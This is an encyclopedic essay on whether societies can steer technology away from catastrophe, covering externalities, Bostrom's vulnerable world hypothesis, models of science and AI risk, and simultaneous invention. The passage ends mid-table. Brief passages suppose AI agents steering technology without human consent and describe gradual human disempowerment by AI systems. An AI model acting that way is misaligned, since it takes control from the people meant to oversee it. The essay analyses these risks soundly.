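# Steering Technological Change: Whether Societies Can Direct Technology Away from Danger

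## What it means to steer technological change

Steering technological change means deliberately altering which technologies arrive, when, in what order, or how people use them, with the long-run results in mind. The alternative is unguided development, in which people decide each step without anyone choosing the overall course. Much writing on technology policy, and more recently on artificial intelligence (AI), is about whether societies can steer and what happens to them if they cannot.

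Economists use "steering" fairly narrowly. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, study how to guide innovation when it threatens to devalue labour, and in their model this guidance does more good where social safety nets are less efficient. They assume that human decisions drive progress, at least for now, as they explain in a talk on the same work (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2022). The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), an association of researchers, uses the word more broadly. The working group described in IPSP's *Steering technological change* wants democratic control over new technologies, with the public good ahead of profit. Holden Karnofsky uses the word more broadly still in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He compares the world to a ship. Rowing means speeding it towards wherever it is already going,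 through more science and growth; anchoring means holding it in place; and steering means anticipating where it might end up and acting on that. Karnofsky's sense is the useful one for questions about danger, because a technology can raise wages while putting cities at risk.

### A course that nobody chose

Technological development can be unguided even when engineers plan products, firms plan investments, and legislators pass statutes about both, because nobody decides what the overall result should be. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, gives a clear example from outside technology. Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland. No one planned this, and Odum thinks the public would probably have supported keeping the marshes. But people converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and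 the marshland was lost before anyone had asked whether it should be kept.

Regulation does not by itself change this. Odum complains that the US federal agencies responsible for large environmental decisions in his time tied themselves up in red tape and left those decisions to lower levels by default. A country can strictly regulate the brakes, bumpers and exhaust pipes of cars without ever deciding how far its towns should depend on them. In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee makes a related complaint that privacy law has brought small print and pop-up windows but little privacy. A rule counts as steering when the people who write it consider the technology's long-run course and the rule alters that course, though plenty of regulation that does neither is still worth having.

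Two mechanisms explain much of how individually sensible decisions add up to a bad result. One is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. When a Los Angeles family bought a car in the 1940s, the price covered the steel and labour but not the smog that the neighbours breathed. Odum traces the decline of the city's air to thousands of decisions to add one more factory or family car. The other mechanism is the collective action problem, in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps to produce a result that all of them would rather avoid. Fishermen who hunt green turtles, another of the declining species Odum cites, face this problem. Each gains by taking one more turtle, and if he holds back, the next boat will probably take it instead, so they all continue until no turtles are left. Unlike the neighbours in Los Angeles,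 who may have had no part in the sale that harmed them, the fishermen harm themselves, and they would gladly sign an agreement to stop if each could trust the others to keep it.

### Five things a society might change

A proposal to steer technology can aim at any of five things, and people who argue about "steering" may mean different ones. The bluntest is whether anyone develops a technology at all, as when campaigners want states to outlaw weapons that pick their own targets.

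A gentler form of steering changes the direction of innovation, meaning which of several possible lines inventors pursue. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) distinguishes direction from the total amount of innovation, which economists have studied for much longer. He contrasts antibiotics with dietary supplements. Both came out of new research, and in the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on supplements, though he knows of no well-established studies showing that supplements work. A government could keep its research budget the same and still want more of it to go towards things like antibiotics.

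Pace is how fast a technology, or technology in general, advances. The people Karnofsky calls rowers want to increase it. Order is the sequence in which technologies arrive. A vaccine is far more useful if it exists before someone learns to build the matching virus than if it arrives ten years later. Differential technology development is the usual name for policies that speed up protective technologies and delay risky ones.

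That leaves use, meaning what people do with a technology once they have it. Acemoglu's clearest example shows why use should be considered separately. The work of Fritz Haber, Carl Bosch and other chemists early in the twentieth century led to synthetic fertilisers, which massively raised crop yields, and to large-scale production of more powerful explosives, which killed millions. A ban on the chemistry would have prevented the larger harvests as well as the explosives, so anyone who wanted only the fertiliser had to influence how the chemistry was used.

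In practice the five overlap. Slowing one technology also moves it later in the order in which technologies arrive, and a ban that a few countries ignore may only slow the technology's development.

### Forecasting, adaptation and central planning

Forecasting is part of steering but cannot replace it. An official who correctly predicted in 1940 that cars would pollute the air of Los Angeles would not have steered the technology unless someone acted on the prediction.

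Adaptation is a society's response to a harm that has already arrived. Lee asks why people are trying so desperately "to catch up with yesterday's disasters" while today's fester. The line between adaptation and steering is not sharp, however. A city that restricts driving on smoggy days is adapting. If it responds to the smog by announcing exhaust limits that will tighten for twenty years, so that manufacturers start work on different engines, it has begun to steer.

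Lee doubts that anyone steers technology much. He thinks software engineers resemble agents of mutation in an evolutionary process, and that their tools, users and surrounding culture shape the outcome more than the engineers' intentions do. He does not go as far as technological determinism, the family of claims that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it, because he thinks the influence runs both ways. He concludes that humans never had control but can nudge technology, and that "even a supertanker can be redirected by gentle nudging". A deliberate nudge, given with the long run in mind, counts as steering by the definition used at the outset. Lee objects to people who expect much more from steering than this, and to laws that constrain only the makers of technology when its users also help to form it.

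Steering also differs from central planning, in which an authority decides what the economy will make and in what quantities. A government might adopt central planning in order to steer, but it is only one possible means. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky, who favours steering, lists historical communism among its embarrassing cases because communists explicitly aimed at a long-term vision of society. Acemoglu assumes that competing firms and scientists are the best people to try out new methods, but holds that the market can still send them in the wrong direction. Where the reason is an externality, officials can in principle measure it and correct for it without superior information about which invention will succeed or a talent for what economists call "picking winners".

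### The Choice Transition

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) identifies the forces that best explain the world at different periods. Ten billion years ago it was physics, ten million years ago biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago the spread of culture. Each gave rise to the next without foresight. Humans can look ahead and steer, but so far they do it well only on small and medium scales, such as when they construct buildings or run mass vaccination campaigns. The world's long-run direction still comes mostly from other sources, including laws and institutions that people once chose and can no longer easily change, natural constraints, and, to a large extent, forces that nobody chose, such as arms races and markets. For instance, many people like to eat meat, and market forces have turned that preference into factory farms that many find repugnant.

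The Choice Transition is their name for a process, perhaps a long one, that would change this situation by making deliberate steering strong enough to govern which new forces emerge, and so to keep its influence. They expect it to happen if a sufficiently powerful agent, or coalition of agents, has the foresight to understand and shape new forces as they emerge, cares significantly about long-term consequences, and has members who can coordinate to carry out what they think would be good.

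They argue that the world today falls far short on all three. On foresight, people do not fully grasp long-run trajectories or how their own actions affect them. People in the 1870s presumably hoped their great-great-grandchildren would live in a world not much like today's, with its nuclear weapons, social media and climate change. Karnofsky is more pessimistic. He can find hardly any salient case of people anticipating a particular development more than ten or twenty years away and intervening successfully, although he thinks some large events are easier to foresee now than they used to be. On preferences, most people focus on the near term. In *Governing for the Future*, Boston calls the same weakness in governments "presentist bias". Coordination fails because of conflict, politics, market failure and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that supervises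 it.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas regard these barriers as matters of degree. People have some foresight, some concern for the long run and some ability to coordinate, and they have attempted large projects, including the US constitution, the abolition of slavery, the United Nations and genetically modified crops. Some succeeded, and all had important consequences that their promoters did not expect. Such mixed examples can show only that deliberate effort sometimes matters, not how often.

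Many people with different preferences could make the transition together, provided they could see trouble coming and agree to avoid it. They could still make most decisions individually. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently informed electorate would qualify, so the idea differs from a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The idea is also neutral about values, so an immortal dictator who steered effectively would qualify as well as a democratic world republic. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas mention the writer C. S. Lewis, who feared that a generation able to shape its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker and subject to its power.

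They think a transition is very likely at some point, for some agent, and unlikely ever to reverse. A reader commenting on the essay objects that if the older forces are all, roughly, forms of Darwinian competition, then permanent steering means controlling every kind of competition forever, including competition within the steering body's own decisions. This is a strong objection to permanence but a much weaker one to steering in the ordinary sense, since a society that keeps a dangerous technology from doing harm for thirty years has steered it, even if it later fails.

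AI could change how well societies steer technology, for better or worse. It might improve foresight by helping people understand the consequences of their actions. It might also improve coordination, since AI assistants could negotiate for people or organisations that lack the time, and AI inspectors could check that commitments are kept without leaking the secrets they see. Automation might concentrate power, because elites have less reason to share it with workers whose labour they no longer need, and coordination is simpler when fewer people hold power. AI agents could also end up steering technology themselves, with or without human consent.

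Less obviously, AI could crowd out steering by intensifying competition. A company today can serve its owners' and employees' values even when doing so makes it less efficient, partly because its rivals cannot expand at will and are also run by people with moral scruples. AI-run rivals might lack both limits. Selection for efficiency and growth would then intensify, and anyone who spent resources on broader aims would lose ground. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that this would permanently prevent a transition, because the actors behind the competing systems could eventually strike a bargain. They add that automated research might make the whole process happen quickly.

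### Smallpox, the car and a carbon tax

Smallpox eradication is the clearest case of a goal chosen and achieved. The history *Re-assessing the Foundations* traces the idea from 1948 on through majority votes at the World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization meet. No single government set the goal. But after the Soviet delegation introduced an eradication resolution in 1959, little progress followed for eight years because there were few staff and little money, according to *Smallpox Eradication*. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* recounts that the organisation's Director-General reportedly wanted an American to run the programme so that Americans would be blamed when it failed.

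An intensified programme to eradicate smallpox began in 1967, when the disease was still endemic in 33 countries and 10 to 15 million people a year caught it. More than 150,000 people worked on the programme, according to an obituary of its director, *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017). The last natural case occurred in October 1977. The Center for Global Development puts the cost at $23 million a year, of which the endemic countries paid about two-thirds.

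By the definition, the smallpox campaign steered the use of a technology. Vaccination was already old, and the campaign changed who received it and for what purpose. It was also easier than most cases because few people stood to gain from keeping smallpox in circulation, whereas people defend a dangerous technology when it makes money or helps win wars.

The shift to the car came from many individual choices, and nobody chose the overall result. The economist Alfred Kahn drew his phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" from the loss of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. As residents travelled more by car, bus and aeroplane, the railway lost revenue. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) relates that the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters. Residents had only been choosing how to make each journey, but together their choices forced the railway to decide whether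 to run trains at all. The decline also reinforced itself. Living Economics notes that as passenger railways became unprofitable, they struggled to attract capital and competent managers, so the service got worse, which gave the remaining passengers a reason to drive.

The example is not quite as strong as Kahn's admirers suppose. The commuters' dismay does not prove that they would have paid what the line cost to run. Some of the decisions were also large, since governments built the highways. But a highway programme determines where roads go, and it is hard to point to any body that compared a country built around cars with the alternatives and chose it. If a ministry had done so, the result would count as steering, however much people later regretted it.

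A carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel emits, is harder to classify because it doesn't specify a technology, but it is meant to change the direction of innovation. Acemoglu argues that when the market price of fossil fuels leaves out the damage they do, too much innovation goes into fossil-fuel technologies. A tax adds that damage to the price, and inventors who expect fossil fuels to be expensive have more reason to work on clean energy. Legislators don't need to know whether solar panels, better batteries or something not yet invented will win. They still need foresight, because somebody has to estimate how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide will do. The same tax passed only to raise revenue would push inventors the same way, but it would not be steering, because steering has to be intended.

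## The argument that societies must steer

A carbon tax is worth having only if the warming it prevents would do more damage than the tax does. The general argument for steering technology has the same structure, and it rests on four premises:

1. Some technologies that people could develop would do catastrophic harm.
2. Competition between firms and between states favours whatever brings profit and power, whether or not it is safe.
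3. Deliberate action can change the outcome.
4. The expected benefit of that action exceeds its cost.

On this argument, societies must steer technology because some inventions could be catastrophic. If no invention could do more harm than the smog of Los Angeles, a society could wait for the damage and then repair it, and steering would be one reasonable policy among others. The argument also depends on competition, because without it people might voluntarily give up a dangerous technology once they understood it.

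### Technologies that could do catastrophic harm

The mathematician John von Neumann raised an early version of the worry in *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay he published while a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He observed that the industrial revolution kept making energy cheaper, human actions easier to control and communication faster. Because human habits and reaction times set the length of most undertakings, people used the extra speed to do larger things over larger areas rather than to finish sooner. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, there was always more territory to expand into, and expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By the 1950s human operations were approaching the size of the earth, and von Neumann thought expansion was ceasing to provide this relief. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in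 war as Manhattan would have been in a contest fought with the weapons of 1900.

He also held that the danger comes from technology's usefulness, so singling out one bad invention would not remove it. His main example was control of the climate. He thought that spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over an ice field could melt the ice and change the local weather, for about what it once cost to build a railway system. The knowledge needed to weaken hurricanes would also help anyone who wanted to use the weather as a weapon.

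The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, finds the same entanglement in biology. Gene therapists need viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system, and so would someone designing a pandemic. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes, excluded from its training data every virus that infects animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, so the model is very poor at generating viruses that infect humans. But they released it openly, and Nielsen is nearly certain that anyone could undo the precaution by training the model further on the missing viruses. Gene therapy companies have a commercial reason to do so.

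In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign that careful policy was responsible.

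To show what a black ball might be like, he alters one fact about nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. Glass, metal and batteries are everywhere, and out of billions of people a few would want to set off an explosion.

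Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when their security is at stake. Human motives vary widely, so many people follow their own interest and a very few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing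 so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. "Easy nukes" stands for technologies that put mass destruction within reach of small groups. In "safe first strike", only powerful states can do the damage, but they have a strong incentive to do it. During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that either superpower could have retaliated after an attack, which gave both a reason to wait. A cheap method of tracking submarines would have rewarded whoever fired first. "Worse global warming" covers cases in which no single person does much harm. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating might have led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Bostrom thinks it plausible that half of humanity would do something of this kind for a private gain of less than 1% of annual income.

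The remaining kind is an accident that even well-coordinated people would cause unknowingly. Nielsen calls these accidents "surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Nuclear history contains a milder case. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and physicists correctly calculated that it would not. Twelve years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Nielsen says he is glad the mistake was about lithium rather than whether the atmosphere would ignite.

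Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Getting from "the urn contains a black ball" to "we will eventually draw it" requires an extra assumption, which he has stated elsewhere as the technology completion conjecture. In the version Sandberg quotes in *Differential Technology Development*, the conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. Nielsen rejects the picture of an urn that people gradually empty, because the number of possible technologies grows so fast that almost all of them will never exist. Which ones do exist therefore depends heavily on which ones people look for.

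The hypothesis is also hard to refute. If civilisation survived another thousand years, a defender could always say that it had "sufficiently" left the default condition. Nielsen instead asks how vulnerable the world is, and expects the answer to change over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Today, he thinks, bioengineering is making it possible for smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

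People disagree about where that trend leads, and the evidence does little to settle it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic harm "recipes for ruin". Nobody knows of one, but he expects that someone will eventually find one if present institutions continue, and cites researchers who accidentally made mousepox lethal. He admits that this expectation is largely intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists because their training taught them how much can be hidden in matter.

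Defences improve too. Fire is a destructive technology that any child can use, and societies live with it because they have changed their surroundings. Nielsen puts US spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, on materials, building codes and alarms. He worries that new threats may spread faster than defences of this kind, which spread only as fast as institutions act.

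A modest version of the premise, that technology can devastate civilisation, is already true. In 1986, when their combined arsenals peaked, the two superpowers held about 70,000 nuclear warheads, more than enough to do so. People still disagree about whether later technologies will do comparable damage while being much easier to obtain.

### What competition selects for

Rivalry can lead careful people to take risks that none of them wants. Bostrom imagines that the wartime physicists had found a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have concluded that they should go ahead with the test.

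Over longer periods, competition can determine how whole societies live. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of agriculture. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if asked. He calls this kind of result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked. Such a future is involuntary by definition but not necessarily bad, since early farming also made today's cities possible.

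Bostrom's earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applies this reasoning to an extreme case. If minds could copy and redesign themselves, those that devoted no time or effort to play, art or friendship might multiply faster than those that did, and even consciousness might disappear if it brought no advantage. He concluded that only a singleton could reliably control such a process. One reply is that a mind with human values could compete as hard as any other while the competition lasted and enjoy itself afterwards. That works only if the competition ends without having changed the mind's values.

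*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to AI without assuming that any machine rebels. Economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems can take over most of these roles, that dependence weakens. A firm or government that keeps humans in charge of decisions may fall behind one that does not, and each time humans give up some control, it becomes harder to avoid giving up more. One objection is that people with reliable AI advisers would foresee this and could use the same systems to organise against it. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that obedient AI would not be enough, since each owner can get exactly what he asks for while the institutions around him gradually stop serving people's interests. Because this situation has not yet fully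 arisen, the argument identifies a mechanism without showing how strong it will be.

There is good evidence that competition leaves room for choice. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive. Constitutions and religions persist for centuries without any obvious economic or military advantage. Competition even rewards safety when the buyer bears the danger, as with brakes, but much less when the danger falls on strangers.

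Assadi thinks the slack that lets people spend on things that do not help them compete may be temporary. It exists because incomes are far above subsistence, but income per head cannot grow forever on fixed resources, and population might catch up. Technology has also been changing too fast for any one set of institutions to drive out the rest. If change slows, competition may have more time to select among them. These points concern the very long run and do little to show that competition will overwhelm choice in the next few decades.

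Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are competitively useful but unwanted. States could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail to appear. Assadi doesn't estimate that chance, but someone who gave each condition a 60% chance of failing, assuming those before it had failed, would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at about 22% or more.

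### Whether deliberate action can change the outcome

Von Neumann agreed with advocates of steering about the danger, but he thought that banning particular technologies was a "pseudosolution". He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, suppressing a dangerous part of them would require halting all technological progress. Attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years. A ban would have to hold worldwide, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage, and an authority able to enforce it would already have solved the international problems that made the ban necessary. Above all, he believed that prohibition went against the whole spirit of industrial civilisation.

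Von Neumann preferred to eliminate war but doubted that it would happen, so he fell back on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Hundreds of small decisions destroyed the marshes Odum described, which is a warning about that remedy. Small decisions add up to something sensible only if the people making them keep track of their combined effect, and von Neumann's day-to-day judgement then begins to resemble steering.

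Von Neumann's own figures also allow a more favourable conclusion than the one he drew. He seems to have thought a delay of several years was achievable, and Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that such a delay could be quite valuable if a powerful new means of defence were about to arrive.

The claim that competition drives technology is also in tension with the claim that people can redirect it. If competitive pressure is overwhelming, nobody can risk steering, and if it is weak, people can avoid many dangers without any special effort. The argument for steering holds only if the pressure is strong enough to produce disaster when each party acts alone, but weak enough for them to resist together. Competition over nuclear weapons has so far fitted that description. The superpowers built arsenals that could have destroyed them both,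 yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and efforts to stop their spread.

### Putting numbers on the benefit and the cost

Even if steering works, it may do more harm than good. Clancy, an economist who wrote his study as a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tries to measure one version of this trade-off. He first estimates the value of science by comparing an average dollar spent on it with a dollar given to a person who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred model, which counts long-run effects on income and health, the dollar spent on science is about 70 times as valuable.

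Clancy then considers the danger that scientific progress may at some point let many more people engineer deadly viruses. The world would face a higher annual risk from then on, a period he calls the "time of perils". Faster science brings higher incomes and better medicine sooner, but it also brings the perils sooner, so the question is whether the earlier benefits outweigh the earlier deaths.

If extinction is impossible, they do so as long as the new dangers raise expected mortality by less than about 0.15% of the population a year. In a world of eight billion people, that is an average of 12 million additional deaths a year. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, would produce the same average if it happened once a century, so on Clancy's accounting the benefits of science would roughly offset the harm from such disasters.

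For the actual risk he turns to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-run dangers and made forecasts. Half were specialists in the subjects concerned, and half were "superforecasters", generalists with a good record on short-term questions. They estimated, among other things, the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. These were the median answers after discussion:

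| By the end of | Engineered pathogen: superforecasters | Engineered pathogen: specialists | Other pathogen: superforecasters | Other pathogen: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% | 1.69% | 5% |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 3.62% | 8.14% |

The superforecasters thought engineered pathogens were half as likely as other pathogens to cause such a pandemic by 2030, but slightly more likely by 2100. Both groups therefore expected something like a time of perils. Yet the forecasts imply a rise in mortality substantially below Clancy's threshold, and he finds that this result holds under various changes to his assumptions about population, health and the timing of the danger.

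Extinction changes the calculation because it also destroys the value of the future. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do, compared with a 20-fold difference for mortality. With the specialists' numbers, one version of the model implies that science should not be accelerated if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Other things being equal, the superforecasters' 140-fold lower risk would raise that threshold 140-fold, to about 14,000 years.

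Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their record is a reason to trust them, but it comes from questions that resolved within a few years, and no one has a record of forecasting extinction. The specialists know more biology, though people who already think a danger is serious may be more likely to spend their careers on it. The answer here depends on which group is right, and a model cannot settle that.

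Clancy's central question is also narrower than whether to steer. He asks about the pace of science as a whole, and a society could leave that alone and still address the dangers directly. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. The benefits lost by slowing science are no argument against such a measure, which has to justify only its own much smaller drawbacks.

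The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), considers a single technology that might make everyone rich or kill everyone. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. The society can use it for as long as it likes and then stop. Another year is worthwhile as long as

growth rate > annual extinction risk × value of a year of life,

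where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. With growth at 10% and risk at 1%, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts the present figure at about six, and it rises as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose.

How quickly it rises depends on how fast people tire of additional consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the society should use AI for 40 years, which would make consumption about 55 times as high and carry about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being levels off faster, at a rate many economists also consider reasonable, the society should stop after four or five years, with consumption up by a little over half and a total risk of around 4%. Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises sharply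 if AI also cures diseases, because to people who care only about their own survival, dying in an extinction is no worse than dying of cancer. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept much less risk.

In an earlier model by Jones, from 2016, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, from 2020, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. In Clancy's summary of the two, a society that grows rich enough will trade some growth for survival. The rising share of research devoted to health is consistent with this. A society might therefore turn towards safety without much prompting, although people buy medicine for themselves, while protection against an engineered pandemic benefits everybody whether or not they pay. Aschenbrenner's model also provides an argument for faster growth. If humanity faces some risk of destroying itself each year until it is rich enough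 to spend heavily on safety, growing faster may be worth a higher annual risk because it shortens the dangerous period.

### The case for leaving technology alone

The people who die because a technology arrived late matter as much as the people a technology kills, but they are harder to identify, and officials seldom have to answer for their deaths. While the smallpox campaign stalled after 1959, the disease went on infecting millions of people a year. Lost growth also compounds. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 50 years ends up 28% larger than one that grows by 1.5%, and poor countries have the most to gain from the extra growth.

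The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts this view most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that technology and markets produce nearly all lasting growth, and that more technology can solve any material problem. Following Friedrich Hayek, he argues that central planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He counts the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back an innovation until they know it is safe, among the enemies of progress. He believes slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he compares those deaths to murder.

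Much of this is right about the past two centuries, and even Bostrom describes the effect of invention so far as overwhelmingly positive. But the claim that more technology will solve the problems of technology assumes that people survive each problem long enough to solve it. That assumption has held for every grey ball, but by definition it would fail for a black one. Andreessen doesn't estimate how likely a black ball is, so his manifesto shows that delay does harm but not that the harm is never worth accepting.

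Past false alarms give his side better support. Paul Ehrlich, in *The Population Bomb* (1968), predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but nothing on that scale happened. Von Neumann expected the crisis of technology to develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980. He also thought that within a few decades people would probably intervene in the climate on a large scale, and that energy might be as free as air. If so able a scientist could be so wrong about both the dangers and the benefits, governments should hesitate before they impose large costs because of a forecast.

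Other warnings were right, and people ignored them. The inventors of asbestos products, leaded petrol and CFCs meant well, as Nielsen says, and few people listened to critics because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to dispute. Millions suffered as a result. We also can't learn much about extinction from the record of past warnings, because no one would be left to record a warning that proved correct.

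Steering can also do harm. If Assadi is right about nuclear power, restrictions meant to protect people have left them breathing smoke from coal. The remedies for the worst dangers could do much more harm than a mistaken regulation. Bostrom thinks a general defence against black balls would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of these measures, on the grounds that they are well known. Weighing the benefits of steering against its harms requires counting those drawbacks, including the chance that a government would use its surveillance powers against its opponents.

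The strength of these objections depends on what a society proposes to give up. Bostrom dismisses a general halt to technology as unrealistic, and thinks that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He would still discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because the technique could make weapons material easier to produce in a small plant and would only slightly lower the price of nuclear energy.

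## Whether technology follows a fixed path

Discouraging research into laser enrichment is worthwhile only if it changes what eventually happens. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that such efforts can delay a technology but seldom do more. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to join it, but much of the argument concerns technology in general. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can slow the water, but it will still reach the valley floor. They think people will end up with much the same technologies whatever anyone now chooses, and that these will arrive in much the same order and manner.

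The argument that technology follows a fixed path starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, several people often make the same invention independently, and societies with no contact arrive at similar technologies. Those who refuse a technology with large economic or military advantages lose out to competitors who adopt it, so proponents of this view expect bans on technologies that have no substitute to fail.

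### Dependencies and simultaneous inventions

Even when some inventions depend on others, the order in which they arrive can vary a lot. Suppose six inventions form two chains of three, one improving attacks and the other improving defences, and each invention after the first in a chain requires the one before it. Of the 720 ways to order six inventions, 20 satisfy these dependencies. In one of those 20, all the defensive inventions arrive before any of the offensive ones, and in another, all the offensive ones arrive first.

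In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago makes this point about computer security. He sees no reason in principle why tools for breaking into computers must come before tools for protecting them. But real chains are often less separate than the ones in the example. Gene therapists and makers of biological weapons need some of the same knowledge about viruses, so people cannot always advance one chain without advancing the other.

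The essay's best example of simultaneous invention is aluminium. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties and unaware of each other's work, discovered how to extract the metal by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. But they had read much of the same chemistry, everyone in the field knew that cheap aluminium would be valuable, and better dynamos had recently made large currents affordable.

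The telephone is a weaker example. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor was still working on a device. Barnett and colleagues call the designs almost identical. Both men had started from the same commercial problem of sending several telegraph messages along one wire at once. Historians also still argue about whether Bell's side learned of Gray's design from the patent office. In 1886 a patent examiner swore that he had shown Bell the caveat, contradicting his earlier sworn statement, and Bell denied it.

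The history of the jet engine suggests that a single decision can affect when a technology arrives. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran engines in 1937. Whittle had applied for his patent in 1930, but the Air Ministry would not fund the work, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could not afford the renewal fee. Britain might have had a working jet engine several years earlier if an official had decided to fund him.

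The essay relies on the sociologist Robert Merton for the general pattern. He thought that multiple discovery was normal in science and that discoveries made by only one person were the exceptions that needed explaining. In the early 1960s he reported on 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had studied. In a few cases, as many as nine people had made the same discovery independently. He also argued that multiple discoveries are more common than they appear, because a scientist who finds that a rival has already published will usually drop the project, leaving only one discoverer on record.

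The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's cases with what chance would produce. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. On average about 368 apples attract one hand, and about 264 attract more than one:

| People making the same discovery | Merton and Barber's cases | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
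| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four or more | 34 | 19 |

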